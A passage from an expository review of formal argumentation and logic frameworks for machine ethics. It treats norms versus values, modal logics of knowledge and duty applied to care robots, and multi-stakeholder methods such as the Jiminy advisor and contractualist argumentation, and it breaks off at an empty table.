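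One way to represent a prohibition is to delete the forbidden actions from the model, so that the agent cannot perform them. The physical equivalent is to put bollards at the entrance to a park where vehicles are banned. A designer can then prove that no vehicle will enter, but only for the situations in the model. If someone has a heart attack in the park, the bollards keep the ambulance out, endangering someone they were meant to protect. Bench-Capon and Modgil add that a rule nobody can break is more like a rule of a game than a moral or legal norm.

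The other method is to give the agent explicit rules, usually backed by sanctions. The agent can now break a rule, but the rules may conflict or fail to cover a new situation, and the threat of punishment discourages justified violations. The authorities could waive the penalty if they agreed that a violation was justified. Bench-Capon and Modgil point out in *When and How to Violate Norms* that authorities often do not agree, and give Gandhi and Mandela as examples.

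### The ant and the grasshopper

Bench-Capon and Modgil's alternative starts from Aesop's fable of the ant and the grasshopper. In summer, each can work or play. If both work, both have food for the winter and enough left over for a feast before the next summer. If only the ant works, the grasshopper has to ask it for food in winter. If the ant gives some, both survive. If it refuses, the grasshopper dies. They model this as an AATS+V, the kind of state-transition model used to generate the arguments about speed cameras.

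In summer, each animal has four arguments:

- Do not play, because this risks your life.
- Work, because this makes the later feast possible.
- Play, because you will enjoy it.
- Do not work, because you will not enjoy it.

In the fable, an animal that plays survives only if the other one works and shares its food, so anyone who ranks life above pleasure has a strong reason to work. This supports a first norm against playing. But playing is still tempting, since the other animal may be generous. Bench-Capon and Modgil cite simulations in which norms collapsed unless agents punished violators and also punished those who failed to punish. In the fable, the punishment is to withhold food, so the society needs a second norm against giving it.

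Whether values justify this second norm depends on which ones are in the model:

| Values at stake in winter | Ranking | What the ant does |
|---|---|---|
| ant's pleasure, grasshopper's life | pleasure first | refuses |
| ant's pleasure, grasshopper's life | life first | gives |
| the same, plus justice | justice first | refuses |
| the same, plus justice and mercy | mercy first | gives |

The first ranking cannot justify a norm because it is selfish, but justice can, since the grasshopper knew that winter was coming and is trying to live off the ant's work. Mercy gives the same result as the parable of the prodigal son, whose father takes him back after he has wasted his inheritance. A compromise obliges the ant to meet the first request and allows it to give food only once. To represent this compromise, the model has to record earlier violations.

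The deletion method can produce either ending by removing the ant's option to give or its option to refuse, but it cannot provide a reason for choosing one ending over the other. Values give the ant a reason that it can state and others can dispute.

However, this justification is only as sound as the choice of values and the way they are assigned to actions. Bench-Capon and Modgil add justice as a value because it justifies refusing the grasshopper. They also describe a version in which the ant enjoys the grasshopper's singing and owes payment for it, so justice favours giving, although only the description of the events has changed. A modeller who can add and relabel values freely can justify almost any norm, so the choice of values must itself be defended. Bench-Capon and Modgil suggest drawing value rankings from court decisions and a society's stories, but the fable and the parable support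 opposite rankings.

### Prudence, morality and law

The ant's choice also shows that "should" has more than one meaning. Atkinson and Bench-Capon, in *Addressing Moral Problems Through Practical Reasoning*, distinguish three:

- *Prudence* considers only the agent's own interests, as in "you should wear a coat when it is cold".
- *Morality* also considers the interests of others whom the action affects, as in "you should tell the truth".
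- *Law* depends on a legal system with authority over the agent, as in "you should pay your taxes".

Atkinson and Bench-Capon apply the distinction to Hal and Carla, but it also fits the ant. Prudentially, the ant ought to refuse to give food, because giving reduces its own feast. Under Atkinson and Bench-Capon's test for moral choice, agents should not rank their own lesser values above more important values of others, so in the model with only life and pleasure, the ant morally ought to give. If the society has a law against giving food, the ant legally ought to refuse. A single operator O would make these judgements contradictory, although they are consistent when the three meanings of "ought" are distinguished. A system therefore needs either a separate operator for each meaning or a label on every norm that identifies its source.

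### When a norm should give way

Bench-Capon and Modgil use the same reasoning to justify breaking a norm. British drivers must keep left, a rule that serves safety and progress. Suppose a parked van blocks the lane and another car is approaching. Both drivers can stop in time. Each can continue, slow down, stop, change lane or mount the pavement, so there are 25 joint actions.

A driver who obeys the rule and continues, even at a lower speed, hits the van. Stopping is safe but gives up progress. Changing lane promotes progress if the oncoming driver stops, but causes a head-on collision if they carry on. Mounting the pavement endangers pedestrians. Most drivers would obey the rule and stop. If no car is approaching, changing lane brings progress at no risk, so it is better than stopping or using the pavement. The values therefore give the driver a reason to break the rule, and to do so by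 changing lane rather than mounting the pavement. A list of exceptions could also cover this case, but only if someone had thought of it in advance.

### Do norms reduce to values?

Atkinson and Bench-Capon come close to the view that norms are only shortcuts, which they take from the philosopher R. M. Hare. On this view, people who face a serious moral question think about the particular situation, then condense the answer into a principle to save effort next time. Norms are therefore a product of moral reasoning rather than its starting point. This explains why societies have the norms they do, and when an agent should stop and think again. The deontic frameworks described above do not explain this, because they take the norms as given.

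The road example also suggests a difficulty for the view. Safety is a reason for everyone to drive on the same side, but not for choosing the left. Keeping left is safe in Britain only because other drivers also keep left. A value-based agent can account for this, since its model covers the actions of others, but it then has to predict that they will follow the norm, so the explanation depends on the norm as well as the agent's values.

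Promises are another difficult case for reducing norms to values. Bench-Capon and Modgil base the norm of honouring agreements on the value of honesty, which it promotes. They rank honesty just below life so that it outweighs the other reasons an agent will usually have to break an agreement. The ranking is sensible, but honesty here means almost the same as honouring agreements, so reducing the norm to the value comes close to renaming it.

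Bench-Capon and Modgil expect a full model of an ethical agent to combine value-based reasoning with deontic logic and a model of the agent's beliefs and intentions. They also quote a reviewer who suspected that formal work concentrates on norms because of the present limits of modelling, not because anyone thinks values should be left out.

### Norms as constraints, values as objectives

Sileno and Zurek (2026), in *Norms, Values, and other Ethical Constructs*, give the two notions different jobs. An action either complies with a norm or violates it, so they treat norms as constraints. Actions promote values to different degrees, so they treat values as objectives. Let *s* be the current state, and let *v*(*s*, *a*) be a number for how well action *a* promotes a value in that state. The norms determine an acceptable region AR, a set of pairs of states and actions. The best action is then:

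```
a*(s)  =  argmax v(s, a)   over all actions a such that (s, a) is in AR
```

The agent discards the unacceptable actions and picks the one with the highest value from the rest. If several values matter, the agent first combines them into one number, for example by a weighted sum. Which actions are acceptable depends on a default. Under a permissive default, every action that is not forbidden is acceptable, as in the doctrine about weak permissions, while under a restrictive default, only actions that some norm explicitly permits or requires are acceptable.

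An agent without norms is a special case in which every action is acceptable, and an agent without values is one in which all acceptable actions are equally good. Sileno and Zurek also show that one can rewrite values as norms, for instance by forbidding every action whose value falls below a threshold, though this loses some information. They still see practical reasons to keep norms and values separate. Other people can often check immediately whether an agent has complied with a norm, while an action's effects on a value may be delayed or uncertain.

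Suppose the driver behind the parked van sees no approaching car, and the values are 0 for waiting, 5 for crossing into the other lane and −10 for mounting the pavement. If the norms forbid crossing and mounting the pavement, the acceptable region contains only waiting, so the driver waits, possibly for hours. Bench-Capon and Modgil's driver would cross. Under the formula alone, an agent never breaks a norm it is able to follow, however valuable breaking it would be. Sileno and Zurek acknowledge that the constraints may exclude valuable actions, and regard assessing the norms as a separate, continuing task.

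If a sign also forbids stopping, every action violates some norm, so the acceptable region is empty and the formula has no solution. Sileno and Zurek call this an unresolved normative conflict. To resolve it, they add a function that takes the norms, the values and the current state, and returns overriding rules for that state. These rules must make the region non-empty again. For example, if the rules suspend the ban on crossing, crossing becomes the only acceptable action.

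This has the odd consequence that an extra prohibition gives the driver more freedom, because the function applies only when norms conflict. Sileno and Zurek mention one remedy, which is to override a norm whenever the gain in value exceeds a critical threshold. The function also needs limits, because if it could suspend any norm and always chose the one whose suspension allowed the most valuable action, the agent would act in every such conflict as if it had no norms. Sileno and Zurek present their formalisation as a sketch and leave the exact procedure open. An argumentation framework could provide it, since an argument that a norm does not apply in this state is also a reason for suspending it.

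None of these systems makes a duty depend on what the agent knows. In the weapon story, Smith knows that the colleague is planning a crime. Van Berkel and Strasser's formal version contains two norms and a constraint but no facts, so the dilemma would be the same if Smith had heard only a rumour or nothing at all.

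## What changes when one argument can speak of both knowledge and duty?

Smith's duty to prevent the crime should depend on whether he knows about the plan. To express this, a logic must allow a sentence about knowledge to appear inside a duty. In *Using n-ary multi-modal logics in argumentation frameworks to reason about ethics*, Leturc and Bonnet (2024) build arguments from a logic with operators for duties, mental states and choices. An earlier version, published in French in the *Journées d'Intelligence Artificielle Fondamentale* (JIAF, 2022), sets out the construction step by step.

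### Operators for choices, knowledge and duties

"N-ary" means that an operator can take any number of sentences:

| Sentences | Example | Interpretation in a model |
|---|---|---|
| none | "the agent cycles" | a set of worlds |
| one | "the agent knows that *p*" | arrows from worlds to single worlds |
| two | "given *p*, *q* ought to be true" | arrows from worlds to pairs of worlds |

Operators that take no sentences represent an agent's choices or mark something as morally worthy. For duties, the first world in each pair is a situation where a norm might apply, and the second is an ideal outcome for it. "Given *p*, *q* ought to be true" holds at a world if, in every pair that world's arrows lead to, *q* is true at the second world whenever *p* is true at the first.

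A modeller can use a separate duty operator for each value, such as one for the environment and one for saving time. In an ordinary value-based argumentation framework (VAF), the modeller attaches a value to each argument by hand. In the JIAF version's worked example, the duty operator in an argument's conclusion determines its value, so every argument for an environmental duty has the environment as its value.

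The two fields can be connected more simply because, as Chesñevar and colleagues point out, a Dung framework is already a possible-worlds structure, with arguments as worlds and attacks as arrows. Leturc and Bonnet reject this approach because arrows that represent attacks cannot also represent what an agent knows or ought to do.

### What counts as an argument?

An argument is a pair (Φ, α), where Φ is a finite set of premises and α is the conclusion. The premises must be consistent and imply α, and none can be superfluous. For example, "Smith knows about the plan" and "if Smith knows about the plan, he ought to prevent the crime" together support "Smith ought to prevent the crime".

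The natural definition of "imply" is that α is true at every world where all the premises are true. The JIAF version instead requires α to be true at every world of any model in which the premises are true at every world. If "the tablets are vital" is true at every world in a model, it is true at every world the robot cannot rule out, so the robot knows it. The JIAF version therefore makes "The tablets are vital, so the robot knows that they are" a valid argument. This is unwelcome, because even the careless care robot would then know about the danger.

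Checking the implication one world at a time avoids this. Leturc and Bonnet's conjectures about their proof system also depend on that definition. One conjecture is that α follows from Φ exactly when "if Φ, then α" is valid. Since "if the tablets are vital, the robot knows that they are" is not valid, this conjecture would be false if the robot's knowledge followed from the tablets being vital.

The ordinary attacks between such arguments all come from contradictions. An argument *rebuts* another if its conclusion is equivalent to the negation of the other's conclusion. It *undercuts* another if its conclusion is equivalent to the denial of some of the other's premises taken together, and it is a *defeater* if its conclusion implies such a denial. (ASPIC+ calls attacks on premises undermining, and uses "undercutting" for attacks on a defeasible step.)

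### Why contradiction leaves a dilemma undecided

Leturc and Bonnet show that ordinary attacks are *quasi-symmetric*, which means that any argument that attacks another must itself have an attacker. The attacker need not be the argument it attacked. Take these two:

- A: The tablet box is full. If it is full, the patient has not taken his tablets. So he has not taken them.
- B: The patient has taken his tablets. If he has, he is safe. So he is safe.

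A attacks B by contradicting its first premise. B does not attack A, because "he is safe" contradicts nothing in A. But B's first premise supports a third argument:

- C: The patient has taken his tablets. So it cannot be true both that the box is full and that a full box means he has not taken them.

C attacks A. The same construction works for any attack on an argument's premises:

1. Suppose that A has the premises Φ, and that its conclusion contradicts some of B's premises. Call those premises Ψ.
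2. Φ implies A's conclusion, so Φ and Ψ cannot all be true together.
3. If everything in Ψ is true, then something in Φ is false. Ψ therefore implies "not all of Φ".
4. Ψ is consistent, because it is part of B's premises. After we remove any superfluous members, it supports an argument that attacks A.

If A rebuts B instead, B simply rebuts A in return.

This prevents the grounded extension from growing beyond its first step, which accepts every unattacked argument. By quasi-symmetry, these arguments attack nothing, so they cannot defend other arguments, and the procedure stops. In the newspaper dispute, nothing attacked the claim that the letter was a forgery, so that claim reinstated the spokesman's statement. If every step were deductive and the graph contained every possible argument, it would include an argument from the letter against the forgery claim, and neither side would win.

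Suppose one argument concludes that a robot ought to tell the nurse and another that it ought not to. If the logic treats these conclusions as contradictory, each argument has an attacker and the grounded extension contains neither. If the logic instead uses one operator for duties about life and another for duties about privacy, the conclusions do not contradict each other, so neither argument attacks the other. The robot may then accept both and still have no answer about what to do.

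### Attacks between opposed operators

Leturc and Bonnet therefore add *modal attacks*, which come from oppositions between operators. The JIAF version illustrates them with a dispute about lying:

- *Never*: according to some doctrine, one ought not to lie, whatever the circumstances.
- *Rescue*: given that a life is under threat, one ought to lie.
- *No threat*: no life is under threat.

Never and Rescue use different duty operators, so they do not contradict each other. But the modeller can declare that one operator opposes the other when they require incompatible things. Never then attacks Rescue, because "do not lie" is incompatible with "lie".

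The argument *No threat* attacks *Rescue* in a different way, by showing that no life is under threat here. It leaves open what one should do when a life is under threat. The modeller allows this attack by declaring that a fact can attack a duty if it denies the duty's condition. *Rescue* does not attack *No threat*, because a duty that applies when somebody is in danger is not evidence that anybody is in danger.

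The full definition is a table with an entry for each ordered pair of operators and for each pairing of a plain fact with an operator. Each entry lists which parts of the two sentences must be contradictory or equivalent for the first to attack the second. Because the pairs are ordered, an entry under which Never attacks Rescue does not make Rescue attack Never. Modal attacks therefore need not be quasi-symmetric, which Leturc and Bonnet consider highly relevant to deciding a dilemma.

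ASPIC+ can also produce one-way attacks, because an argument that a defeasible rule does not apply may have no attacker. For this, the modeller must name the rule and provide a way to argue against applying it, whereas Leturc and Bonnet's table covers every argument that uses a given pair of operators.

### Car, bus, bike or foot?

In the JIAF version's worked example, an agent can travel by car, public transport, bike or on foot. The user has a car but no bike. There is a health crisis, the roads are clear, and the trip is not an emergency. The main duties are:

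| Value | Duty | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| health | cycle | none |
| authority | avoid public transport | health crisis |
| environment | do not drive | none |
| environment | do not drive | traffic jam |
| saving time | drive | emergency and clear roads |
| saving time | do not walk | emergency |

Facts outrank all values, and the values rank in the order health, authority, the environment and saving time. The facts rule out the three duties whose conditions do not hold, and the lack of a bike rules out cycling. The agent accepts the remaining duties to avoid driving and public transport, so the user should walk.

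The ranking of the four values does not affect this result. The only argument for driving fails because there is no emergency, so the argument against driving would survive even if saving time ranked first. The example shows how facts can cancel duties, but it does not test how the framework settles conflicts between values.

One of its attacks also does not follow from the table of oppositions. In the table, a necessary truth can attack a duty only by denying the duty's condition. The duty to cycle has no condition, and the lack of a bike conflicts with what the duty requires. The table therefore needs an entry for the principle that "ought" implies "can", so that an action's impossibility counts against a duty to perform it. The principle is reasonable here, but more controversial when people have made their duties impossible to fulfil, for example by spending money they owe.

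### The care robots again

The following application to the care robots is an illustration and does not come from Leturc and Bonnet. It uses three duties:

```
Report    for life:     tell the nurse         if the robot knows about the danger
Silence   for privacy:  do not tell the nurse  if the robot promised confidentiality
Look up   for life:     check the database     if the robot does not know but can check
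```

The table lists two kinds of attack. A fact attacks a duty if it contradicts the duty's condition. A duty to protect life and a duty to protect privacy attack each other if they require incompatible actions. Suppose facts rank first, life second and privacy third.

| Robot | What the facts rule out | What the robot ought to do |
|---|---|---|
| Informed | Look up, because it already knows | tell the nurse |
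| Misinformed | Report, because it does not know; Look up, because it has no other source | keep the patient's confidence |
| Careless | Report, because it does not know | check the database, and keep the patient's confidence meanwhile |

Only the informed robot faces a conflict between life and privacy, and the ranking resolves it in favour of Report. The careless robot should stay silent only until it has checked. It then knows about the danger, so the fact that ruled out Report no longer holds and the robot has to tell the nurse.

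The three robots now get three different answers, whereas they all got the same one under the VAF. The argument "The robot did not know about the danger" attacks only the duties that depend on the robot's knowledge, not the claim that there is a danger.

A reviewer of the case could add a separate operator for objective duties, and a duty to report whenever there is a danger. If the table does not list objective and subjective duties as conflicting, the reviewer can accept both that the misinformed robot objectively ought to have told the nurse and that it had no duty to do so given what it knew.

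The duty to look things up does not follow from the logic, so someone has to add it. Logical omniscience also remains a problem, because a careless robot that had read all the relevant facts but never put them together would count as informed.

### Who chooses the oppositions?

The table reduces the number of decisions a modeller has to make, because four duty operators form sixteen ordered pairs, however many arguments use them. The table is also easier to inspect than hundreds of arrows drawn one at a time.

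But an entry may involve a moral judgement. In the dispute about lying, suppose a life really is under threat and values are not ranked. If the modeller lets Never attack Rescue but not the reverse, Never has no attacker, so one must not lie. If only Rescue attacks Never, one must lie, and if each attacks the other, the dilemma returns. The logic provides no basis for choosing among these tables, so a one-way attack can settle a dilemma between duties only if someone has already decided which duty should prevail.

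One-way attacks by facts are much less controversial. Almost everybody would agree that the rule "if a life is under threat, lie" gives no reason to lie when nobody is in danger.

The JIAF version defines the framework with and without a ranking of values. If there is a ranking, one-way attacks between duties can clash with it. Suppose the table lets privacy attack life but not the reverse, while the ranking puts life first. The only attack then fails, so the informed robot accepts both the duty to tell the nurse and the duty not to. It is safer to let conflicting duties attack each other and leave the choice to the ranking, where the moral judgement is easier to see.

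### Conflicts between more than two duties

Suppose the trip in the transport example becomes an emergency and the roads are still clear. The duties to drive and not to walk now apply. The environment outranks saving time, so the duty not to drive defeats the duty to drive. The agent then accepts that it ought not to drive, ought not to take public transport and ought not to walk. The user has no bike, so every option is ruled out.

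The table does not detect this problem because it compares only two sentences at a time. Any two of the three duties are compatible, and the conflict appears only when we consider all three along with the missing bike. If saving time outranked the environment, the agent would drive and the problem would not arise.

Researchers in structured argumentation use *rationality postulates* to exclude results like this. Typical postulates require the conclusions in an extension to be consistent and to include whatever strictly follows from them. The emergency case arguably satisfies the consistency postulate as worded, because the three duties use different operators and so do not contradict one another, but it still leaves the agent no acceptable choice. Leturc and Bonnet do not prove any such postulates in the JIAF version. Van Berkel and Strasser's system would detect the conflict, because it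 checks whole sets of norms against the constraints.

### What it takes to compute

The number of possible arguments grows quickly with the number of premises. Twenty premises have more than a million subsets, and one subset can support many conclusions. The JIAF version keeps twelve arguments and leaves out those that neither support a decision nor attack an argument that does. Some such selection is unavoidable, but it can change the result. If a modeller includes arguments A and B about the tablet box but leaves out C, A has no attacker and the dispute seems settled.

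Finding the attacks requires many logical tests. Even in the simplest modal logic, testing whether a set of sentences is consistent is PSPACE-complete, which is at least as hard as any NP-complete problem and probably harder. The table of oppositions also needs checking, since an entry makes no sense if it requires the same two parts to be both equivalent and contradictory. Leturc and Bonnet show that this check is NP-complete. Its difficulty should seldom matter in practice, because two operators with two places each have only four pairs of places to compare.

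### Weighing reports by their strength

Bringsjord, Govindarajulu and Giancola (2021), in *Automated argument adjudication to solve ethical problems in multi-agent environments*, start with an "adjudicator" agent that must solve an ethical problem after receiving conflicting reports from other agents. One agent reports that a claim is true, another that it is false, and a third that the adjudicator should believe neither and consider some other claim likely. The adjudicator must still reach a recommendation in time and justify it to the humans it advises.

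Bringsjord and colleagues use a *cognitive calculus*, a formal language with a set of inference schemata, or patterns for drawing conclusions. The language covers knowledge, belief, desire, perception and communication, as well as notions such as "obligatory" and "forbidden", so one argument can mention both what an agent knows and what it ought to do, as in Leturc and Bonnet's logic. Unlike in that logic, statements can have degrees of strength, which help to decide between conflicting arguments.

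The philosopher John Pollock had already used strengths in a program called OSCAR. Each premise gets a number from 0 to 1, and an argument that relies only on stronger statements can defeat an uncertain one. Bringsjord and colleagues admire OSCAR but object that it is limited to first-order logic, which cannot represent knowledge and belief without allowing false conclusions.

Argument strengths would help the care robots handle conflicting facts. If the patient's record lists the tablets as vitamins and the pharmacy database lists them as heart medicine, a value ranking ranks both reports first, so they defeat each other. With strengths, an adjudicator could give the database more weight.

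The strength of the evidence for a duty is different from the duty's importance. A robot may be certain that it promised confidentiality and only fairly sure that the patient is in danger. If the better-supported argument always won, the robot would stay silent. Bringsjord and colleagues have the designer choose an ethical theory separately, so argument strength need not determine which duty matters more. *Weighted Assumption Based Argumentation to reason about ethical principles and actions* (2025) also uses numbers in ethical argumentation, in a system whose arguments rest on assumptions that other arguments can attack.

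Bringsjord and colleagues also criticise ASPIC+, arguing that its defeasible rules conflict with their requirement that a machine be able to check every inference, including uncertain ones. This objection seems too strong, because a program can check whether an ASPIC+ argument applies a defeasible rule correctly, just as it can check whether an argument from analogy follows its schema. In both cases, the conclusion may still be false.

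The reasoner must also be able to attempt problems that no algorithm can solve in general, such as proving theorems in first-order logic. If an argument is valid, a program can eventually find a proof. But to accept the argument safely, the program must also establish that no counterargument succeeds, which no program can always do. An agent with a deadline has to act on the counterarguments it has found so far. The basic version of Leturc and Bonnet's logic avoids this problem because it has no quantifiers, but without them it cannot directly state a rule about every patient.

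### Was this the first such framework?

The 2024 article's claim that no earlier work combined modal logic and argumentation to reason about ethics is too broad. Bringsjord and colleagues had published their adjudicator three years earlier. Dong, Markovich and van der Torre (2021) had discussed how to argue about the "right to know", which involves both knowledge and obligation, and had connected this question with privacy and ethics. Luo and colleagues had combined modal logic with value-based argumentation, although their operators describe only actions.

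Some other predecessors are less direct. *Strategic Argumentation is NP-Complete* (2013) describes an agent logic with rules for beliefs, intentions and obligations, but it is about arguing strategically, not ethics. In *Normative Reasoning with Expressive Logic Combinations*, Fuenmayor and Benzmüller combine modal, deontic and epistemic logics to assess ethical arguments with a proof assistant, a program that checks formal proofs. This tests whether an argument is valid, not which arguments survive one another's attacks.

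The JIAF version claims more narrowly that no earlier argumentation framework was based on the possible-worlds semantics of normal modal logics, which include the logics of knowledge and obligation described above. Even this is debatable, since each of Luo and colleagues' arguments records that a modal sentence is true in a model. The more distinctive contribution is the table of oppositions, in which attacks between duties, choices and mental states follow from the operators themselves.

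## How can several people's norms and values lead to one decision?

A value-based framework gives each audience its own answer. This helps explain why people disagree, but a device in a family home has to choose one action, and the parents, the manufacturer and the state may all have views about what it should do. Three recent methods use argumentation to reach a single decision. The first combines people's norms, the second compares their individual objections, and the third weighs the reasons for each option against those for every other option.

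### A smart speaker with three masters

*The Jiminy Advisor* (Liao, Pardo and colleagues, 2023) proposes an ethical advisor for machines, named after the cricket who acts as Pinocchio's conscience. Its stakeholders are the people and institutions that the machine affects. Each stakeholder supplies its norms in advance because it can't be consulted about every decision, as when a smart speaker overhears something and its manufacturer isn't there to ask. A regulative norm creates an obligation, a permissive norm makes an exception to an obligation, and a constitutive norm states that one thing counts as another. For example, a signature can count as a contract.

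If every stakeholder's norms lead to the same available action, such as sounding the alarm when there is smoke in a hospital, the advisor recommends it. In the main example, which is harder, a smart speaker in Norway records its users and has found signs of a grave danger to society.

| Stakeholder | Norm | Argument |
|---|---|---|
| Law | A manufacturer's devices must comply with the law. | Law |
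| Law | Anyone doing business legally in Norway must comply with the GDPR, the European data protection regulation. | GDPR |
| User | A device that collects data should protect its users' privacy. | Privacy |
| User | A device that finds a grave danger should report it. | Report |
| Manufacturer | A device that finds a grave danger should collect data without asking permission. | Collect |
| Manufacturer | Being registered in Norway counts as doing business legally there. | Business |

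The modeller also lists which conclusions conflict:

```
Collect  →  Law  ⇄  Privacy  →  Report
Collect  ⇄  Privacy
Collect  ⇄  GDPR
```

The advisor looks for a recommendation at up to four levels:

1. *Each stakeholder alone.* The law's norms support Law, the manufacturer's support Collect, and the user's support Privacy, which defeats the user's own argument for reporting. Each stakeholder's conclusion conflicts with those of the other two.
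2. *All arguments together.* There are two preferred extensions, one with Collect and Report and the other with Privacy. Law belongs to neither, because it cannot defend itself against Collect.
3. *All norms together.* An argument can now use norms from different stakeholders. The manufacturer's norm about registration triggers the law's norm about the GDPR, which produces the GDPR argument for the first time. There are now three preferred extensions: {Law, Report, GDPR}, {Collect, Report} and {Privacy, GDPR}, leaving out Business, which belongs to all of them.
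4. *Priorities between stakeholders.* The advisor has its own rules about whose norms prevail. The law outranks the manufacturer if the device collects data. It also outranks the user if there is a grave danger, while the user outranks the law if there is none.

At the fourth level, Law defeats both Collect and Privacy, and the defeat of Privacy reinstates Report. The speaker should therefore comply with the law and the GDPR and report the danger. The duty to report comes from the user rather than from any legal norm in the model, and it prevails because the law overrides the same user's wish for privacy.

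Oddly, the verdict has the speaker obey a data protection law while refusing to protect privacy. This happens because the list of conflicts includes one between protecting privacy and complying with the law, but none between protecting privacy and complying with the GDPR. If the speaker had found no danger, the user would outrank the law, and the speaker would have to protect privacy and obey the GDPR but not "comply with the law". Stakeholders write their own norms, but they must all use the same list of conflicts.

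Pooling the norms made the dilemma worse here, but it can also resolve one. In a variant, Liao and colleagues replace the norm about the GDPR with one that permits companies doing business in Norway not to protect privacy. At the third level, this leaves a single extension, in which the speaker should comply with the law and report the danger. They count the permission as defeating Collect as well as Privacy, though it is hard to see why a permission to neglect privacy should count against collecting data. If it did not defeat Collect, there would still be one extension, but in it the speaker should collect data without permission and report the danger.

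An earlier design relied on a general ranking of values. *Building Jiminy Cricket* (Liao, Slavkovik and van der Torre, 2019) describes a smart home that detects marijuana in a teenager's room. The law's norms support calling the police, and those of the parents and the manufacturer oppose it. Legality ranks first, so the home calls the police if we compare the two sides by their highest-ranked values. If we compare them by their lowest-ranked values, they tie, because health ranks last and appears on both sides. The 2023 version has no general ranking because stakeholders may not agree on one.

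### When sharing knowledge is enough

In their handbook chapter, Yu and colleagues distinguish six layers at which stakeholders can handle a conflict. Their example comes from the film *I, Robot*, in which two cars have plunged into a river and a passing robot, NS-4, cannot save everyone. NS-4 wants to save the detective Del Spooner, who wants it to save a girl in the other car.

1. *Conclusions only.* Each side states whom to save, which gives them little to discuss.
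2. *Assumptions and reasons.* Spooner argues that the girl has more years ahead of her. NS-4 can attack this argument by pointing out that she has incurable cancer.
3. *Combined norms and knowledge.* The two sides pool what they have, including NS-4's knowledge of the illness, and may agree to save Spooner.
4. *Rules about whose norms prevail.* The advisor may side with NS-4 because it can assess the accident more accurately.
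5. *Waiting.* The parties put off the decision until they know more.
6. *Dialogue.* They try to persuade each other.

Waiting is of little use while two cars are sinking, but sharing knowledge could settle the matter quickly:

```
She has incurable cancer  →  Save the girl  ⇄  Save Spooner
```

Without the argument on the left, this is the same kind of dilemma as the newspaper dispute. Adding that argument gives a grounded extension that contains the diagnosis and the argument for saving Spooner. Nobody has to give up a value or submit to an authority. Spooner was wrong only about the girl's health, so he can still believe that rescuers should save whoever has more years left to live. If he believed instead that rescuers should save children first, however long they have to live, the diagnosis would attack nothing and the disagreement would continue.

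The formal version of the Jiminy advisor cannot represent this change, because all its stakeholders share one set of observed facts from the start. If the girl's illness is among those facts, Spooner can use it even at the first level. But stakeholders can have different constitutive norms, so the advisor can represent one who lacks the expertise to interpret a fact. For example, Spooner could have the girl's test results but no norm by which they count as a terminal illness. NS-4 could then supply that norm at the third level, as the manufacturer supplied the one about being registered in Norway.

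### A secret cigarette

The Jiminy advisor reaches its last verdict by ranking one party above another. The philosopher T. M. Scanlon's contractualism instead permits an action if it can be justified to everyone, meaning that it follows from principles nobody could reasonably reject. *A Contractualist Argumentation Framework for Moral Decision-Making*, by Luis Marcos-Vidal, Giulio Antonio Abbo and Tony Belpaeme, formalizes this test in ASPIC+.

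Scanlon restricts the objections that count. They must be personal, which means that they concern the interests of someone the action affects. They must be individual, so nobody can object on behalf of a total, such as overall welfare. They must also be generic, so that anyone in the same position could raise them. The framework turns these restrictions into a procedure:

1. For each person and each value, a weight records how strongly that person thinks a proposition promotes or violates the value.
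2. Each person has a threshold for each value, and the framework discards reasons whose weight falls below it.
3. Each remaining reason can support an argument for or against the action, together with facts that make it a legitimate objection. For example, a person can object to an injury only if they are the one who would suffer it.
4. If two people's arguments conflict, the one with the greater weight wins. An argument normally contains one reason, and weights never add up.

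In the paper's example, a household robot knows that someone has secretly smoked a cigarette. It is now talking to another person, perhaps the smoker's partner, and has to decide whether to tell them. The weights are:

| | Smoker | Partner |
|---|---|---|
| Privacy | 3 | 1 |
| Autonomy | 2 | 2 |

Every threshold is 2, so only the partner's privacy reason drops out. The rules are:

```
owns the information, would not receive it  ⇒  has a privacy concern
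privacy concern, privacy reason             ⇒  do not tell
owner has consented                         ⇒  the rule above does not apply
would receive it, autonomy reason           ⇒  tell
```

The smoker owns the information and has not consented to sharing it, which gives an argument of weight 3 against telling. The partner could make better-informed choices with the information, which gives an argument of weight 2 for telling. The first argument defeats the second, so the robot keeps the secret. The smoker's autonomy reason also passes its threshold, but it supports no argument, because the last rule applies only to the person who would receive the information.

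The thresholds come from work on motivated reasoning, in which people build arguments only from statements that suit their values. Zurek and Wyner (2022) give an example in *Towards a Formal Framework for Motivated Argumentation and the Roots of Conflict*. Someone who cares little about the taste of coffee has a low threshold and drinks whatever they get, while someone who cares a lot has a high threshold and accepts only good coffee. In the contractualist framework, a high threshold means almost the opposite, that a person will tolerate a lot before objecting.

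If the smoker's threshold for privacy were 4, the robot would disregard the objection of weight 3 and tell the partner. That may be right for someone who cares little about privacy. But if a designer used the original meaning and gave a high threshold to someone who cared deeply about privacy, the robot would disregard that person's objection too.

Other work that uses these thresholds gives each person a separate argumentation framework, and the group accepts only the arguments that survive in all of them. Marcos-Vidal and colleagues consider this too cautious for moral decisions. Suppose a self-driving car must either hit a pedestrian or swerve and scratch its paint. The pedestrian has a very strong reason to want the car to swerve, and the owner has a weak reason to object, yet the two frameworks might share no surviving argument for either action. Comparing the strength of the two reasons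 directly clearly favours swerving.

The framework does not represent what anyone knows, even though the cigarette matters only because the partner does not know about it. If the partner had already found the cigarette end, the robot would reveal nothing new by mentioning it, but the arguments and their weights would be the same. An exception like the one for consent could handle this, but someone would have to add a statement about the partner's knowledge. Marcos-Vidal and colleagues recommend treating the facts as undisputed, so that the framework deals only with moral reasons and other methods can supply the facts.

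### The café or the child

Both methods can return a verdict such as "tell" or "do not tell", but sometimes more than one option is morally permissible. *Balancing for Agent Decision Making through Argumentation* (Yu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) formalises a theory by the philosopher Chris Tucker that allows for this. In Tucker's theory, a reason can have two kinds of weight. Its *justifying weight* measures how strongly it pushes an option towards being permissible, and its *requiring weight* measures how strongly it pushes the alternatives towards being impermissible.

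For example, avoiding severe burns has only justifying weight. It can make staying out of a fire acceptable, but it doesn't oblige anyone to stay out. Saving a child's life has both kinds of weight.

Each option competes against every other option in turn. Write J(*x*, *y*) for the total justifying weight of the reasons for *x* over *y*, and R(*x*, *y*) for their total requiring weight. Then:

- *x* is permissible against *y* if J(*x*, *y*) ≥ R(*y*, *x*).
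- *y* attacks *x* if J(*x*, *y*) < R(*y*, *x*).
- *x* is permissible overall if no option attacks it.

The options are therefore the arguments in a Dung framework, and the permissible ones are those without attackers.

In an example known as "Café or Kid", a child is trapped in a burning building. You can save the child and suffer severe burns (Save), keep a promise to meet a friend at a café (Café), or stand and watch (Bystander). With Tucker's weights, the contests come out as follows:

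| Option | Against | Its justifying weight | Rival's requiring weight | Permissible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
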